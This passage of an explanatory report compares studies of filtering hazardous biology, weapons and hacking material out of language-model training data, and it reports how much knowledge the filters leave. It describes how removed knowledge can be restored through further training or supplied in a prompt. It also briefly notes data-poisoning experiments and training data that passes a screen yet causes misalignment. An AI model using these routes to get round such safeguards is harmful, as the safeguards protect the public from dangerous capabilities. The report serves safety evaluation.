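| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

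On the fill-in version, every filtered model scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing, and the filters removed only a third to a half of that lead. Whether a filter seems to have erased the knowledge or only reduced it therefore depends on the form of the question. The fill-in result is probably closer to the truth, since a model can rule out implausible multiple-choice answers without knowing the subject. But the filtered models' remaining lead on the harder multiple-choice questions could also come from partial knowledge, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

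The filtered models might also have scored badly because their training data contained fewer test-style questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on 98,764 documents of multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

The removal rate was a poor predictor of test scores. The two models whose pretraining text was filtered only by the blocklist averaged 29.9 and 30.4 percent on the two biology tests, although filtering in the last stage of training removed almost twice as many documents for one as for the other.

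The filters did little harm to the models' general ability. With the blocklist alone, the average on the general tests fell by half a point, and the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 44.9 to 43.2 percent. The averages in the other rows rose slightly, mostly because of one test that asks for the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points after the extra multiple-choice practice, so the higher averages are weak evidence that filtering helps.

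A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 550 billion tokens because the model had passed 50 percent on the original test. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with much more training, scored 64.6 percent on the questions where their unfiltered model scored 43.2 percent. It's unclear how much knowledge a filter with the same errors would keep out of a model that learns that much more from its text.

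### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison at Anthropic, using the classifier that had come second in their tests on synthetic documents. They started from a larger pool of data so that the filtered model had as many training examples as the unfiltered one. The harmful subjects they targeted included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they tested the models with multiple-choice questions from the same family as WMDP-Bio.

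The score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with a margin of 0.4 points on each. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction, which is correct for the model's lead over guessing, down from 8.7 points to 5.8. Either the 33 percent figure or the 2.9-point drop could mislead readers about the size of the filter's effect if reported alone.

They found no significant loss on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or code. The results for maths were noisier, with small gains at some thresholds and losses at others. A stricter threshold would have removed more harmful knowledge, but they found that a filter that is too strict mainly hurts performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

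The results don't show that Anthropic's filter was worse than the *Deep Ignorance* one, because the subjects, questions and training text all differ, and Chen and colleagues give the size of their model only as "medium". Their unfiltered model also scored closer to chance, so its score had less room to fall. The best evidence for each filter is the group's comparison of its own filtered and unfiltered models.

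### Filtering single tokens

Both groups removed whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford) describes a method that filters individual tokens about a subject and keeps the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a related subject to keep, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

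In one version of the filtering, the model reads the medical tokens, but the training program doesn't adjust the model's weights for predicting them. The second, stronger version also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computing power a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model. For the largest model, removing tokens was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of more than 7,000, and removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. On common health questions, the token-filtered model was at least ten times less likely to answer correctly than the unfiltered one.

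Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, with no detectable drop in subjects further from medicine. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did.

The token classifier had a lower F1 score on the test set than the document classifier (0.89 versus 0.94), but filtering with it left the model knowing far less medicine. Comparing F1 scores across datasheets can therefore mislead readers, because the scores are comparable only when the filters make the same kind of decision about the same kind of text.

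Accuracy still mattered within each method. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the token labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A very aggressive threshold could compensate, though it removed much other text along with nearly all the medical text. Larger models could still learn the ordinary subjects from what was left, but did somewhat worse on them.

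### Whether filtering works better or worse in larger models

In these experiments, both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because the unfiltered models kept learning medicine from the extra text while the filtered ones learned much less.

But the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. They recommend repeating the measurements on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

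A model trained on filtered data may still learn what the filter was meant to remove. In the poisoning experiments, a few hundred documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour in models of very different sizes, which is a bad sign for any filter that leaves thousands behind. The chess models that had never seen a check still answered checks well, so some knowledge is recoverable from text that no filter would remove. Earlier, GPT-2 picked up some basic French from a few English documents that quoted a sentence or two of it, though a datasheet could truthfully have described the documents in its corpus as English.

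On the other hand, many English documents contain some French, and removing checks from chess leaves most of the game intact. Specialist scientific facts are less likely to follow from general text. If the permitted text doesn't include the result of a particular experiment, a model would have to work it out, which is much harder than completing a familiar pattern. This is a reason to expect filters to work best on precise facts and worst on skills that are mostly ordinary reasoning. No published experiment has tested this with a filtered model anywhere near the size of today's leading ones.

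### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so filtering would offer little protection if a few minutes of training could undo it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the subject they had removed, over 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples). The filtered models resisted this training better than the alternatives in all but one comparison. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within several hundred steps.

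One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid it but didn't change the filtered models' scores. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a high barrier in itself, because someone able to run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. Their whole run took 17 hours on two GPUs. Finding good text to train on may be the greater obstacle. They note that the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, although nobody has measured how much text a determined person would need, or how good it would have to be.

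Rathi and Radford's token-filtering experiments found a smaller advantage for document filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, which reported an advantage of more than a factor of ten over other safeguards. Using 1.8-billion-parameter models, they measured how much medical text it took to bring each one back to the level of an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text as a model that had been through unlearning, a technique for suppressing knowledge after training. The model with token removal needed 13 times as much as the unlearned one. Larger models also needed less text relative to their original training. The size of document filtering's advantage seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

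A user can also supply the information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered subject and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so it complements filtering, but no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

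The risk depends on who has the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a dangerous paper can also read it, so the model adds limited help. This argument is persuasive when the model reads a single abstract, but less so when it can search the web, read 50 papers and combine them. A company that controls access to its model could make use of the same property by filtering its training data and then letting vetted researchers connect the model to a library of the removed material.

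A statement in the documentation that a model's training data was filtered describes the model without its tools. Many commercial models can now search the web, and the text they find there did not go through the filter.

### Knowledge and behaviour

A filter described as removing "harmful" text can target what the text teaches or how it sounds, and the two kinds of filter have different effects. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to push into compliance by using a prompt full of bad examples.

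They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. A model can have these tendencies without having read any particular page. The models they tested were small, and they caution against assuming that large ones behave the same way, but the distinction fits the other results well.

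Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model how to respond to the filtered subject, depending on the method. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal learned this about twice as well as the unfiltered one, but the model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

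In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Passing the screen shows only that the documents met its criteria, so the developer still has to test the model's behaviour.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on the filtered subject so that the facts were wrong. They expected training on these false papers to make the remaining knowledge harder to recover, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better, which also suggests that a few points on a multiple-choice test may have little to do with usable knowledge.

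### Filtered models that companies have released

Companies that release models publish much less about their filtering than these researchers do. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 with a model card that lists hazardous biosecurity knowledge as a target of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues include OpenAI among several developers who mentioned filtering around that time. They note that none gave precise details about what text it removed, how much it removed, what method it used, or how it judged the result.

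OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become by training it further on biology and hacking tasks, and concluded that it still did not reach the level of ability that the company treats as high risk. This test is more useful to a reader than the sentence about filtering, because it concerns the released model and a hostile user. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not report how many examples or training steps it used. Outsiders also can't tell whether the filter made any difference, because they have no unfiltered version to compare.

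Later training creates a similar ambiguity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pretraining filter combined with a separate safety programme. Beam's developers trained one copy of the pretrained model for general ability and another on the principles it should follow, then used both to teach the final model. If Beam refused to answer a hazardous question, a tester couldn't tell whether it lacked the knowledge or had learned to withhold it. The difference matters for an open-weight model because further training can remove a refusal much more easily than it can supply missing knowledge.

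When Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open model would not extend what freely available models can do. It also published a comparison with a version trained without the cuts, and no such comparison is available for gpt-oss. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model 81 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3 percent.

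These scores support several descriptions of the same filter:

- The score fell by 9.5 points.
- The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent.
- The filter removed about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.
- The released model solved about two and a half times as many tasks as its predecessor.

The headline of AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) fits a comparison with the unfiltered version of the model, but hardly a comparison with the old model. Moonshot's claim was also relative. The company said the new model remained behind the best closed ones, and by its own count a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent.

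The phrase "removed from training" can also refer only to later stages of training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company removed security-related data from mid-training, which follows the main pretraining, and from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards success. It kept the general coding tasks. The cuts therefore did not change the corpus on which Kimi K3 was originally trained, and Moonshot's statement does not describe that corpus.

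That may be one reason for the small effect. Another is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as understanding and fixing the program, and Moonshot had increased its training on coding. Maier notes that the company hadn't set out to teach hacking. The ability had grown along with the rest of the later training. If so, Moonshot could have removed most of the remaining hacking ability only by making the model worse at programming.

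Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the 81 percent figure, which makes its own safeguard look modest. It justifies releasing the model anyway by arguing that defenders also benefit, for example when they check old software that rarely gets a security review. Readers can judge that argument better with the figure than with only a statement that the data was filtered.

### What a test adds to a filter description

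The table puts all of these comparisons on the same scale by showing what share of the unfiltered model's lead the filtered model kept. For the multiple-choice and fill-in tests, the lead is the number of points above guessing. For Kimi, guessing would almost never succeed, so the table measures the lead from the previous model's score instead.

| Comparison | Unfiltered | Filtered | Reference score | Share of the lead that remained |
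|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology blocklist, fill-in questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% | None |
| Biology blocklist, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% | 58% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 33.7% | 30.8% | 25% | 67% |
| Moonshot's cuts for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 81.0% | 33.3% | 83% |

Each of these developers could truthfully have written that it had filtered dangerous material from the training data, but nobody could have worked out the last column from that statement, even with the removal rate added. The scores make the descriptions informative because they include the effect of the documents the filter missed, whether or not anyone ever finds them.

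The scores cover only the questions on the test, though, and the tests in the two studies of hazardous knowledge were unusually close to the filters. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist terms from a collection of papers that includes the ones behind the WMDP-Bio questions, and they used the same collection when they tried to restore the knowledge. Chen and colleagues chose among their classifiers partly with documents that a model had written in answer to WMDP questions, then tested the filtered models on WMDP. It is reasonable to test a filter on the subject it targets, but this overlap means that the scores are probably the best case. If the collection left out a dangerous subject, the filter and the test would both omit it, so the filter could let all of that material through without affecting the score.

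The test is also limited by its multiple-choice format, which measures whether a model recognises facts. A long practical task also requires planning and recovering from mistakes, and a model might be able to do those while lacking some of the facts, or the reverse. Moonshot's test is more realistic because the model has to complete the task, but it covers only one kind of attack. A model that did worse on it might be just as good at writing fraudulent emails.

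Cost is one obstacle to training an unfiltered twin of a leading model. A $476,000 computing contract covered all of the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, which a large company could afford, but those models had only 6.9 billion parameters. A twin of a leading model would be extremely expensive, and no company is likely to train one just for its documentation. A developer could instead train several pairs of smaller models, filtered and unfiltered, and publish the trend, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. Readers would then have to trust that the trend continues up to the size of the released model, and Rathi and Radford are unsure that it does.

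Comparisons take less compute when the filter is applied to later stages of training, as Moonshot's was, because both versions can start from the same pretrained model. Even then, a company would need to choose the test before seeing the results, or at least publish the results of every test it ran. Otherwise it could report only the subject on which its filter looked best.
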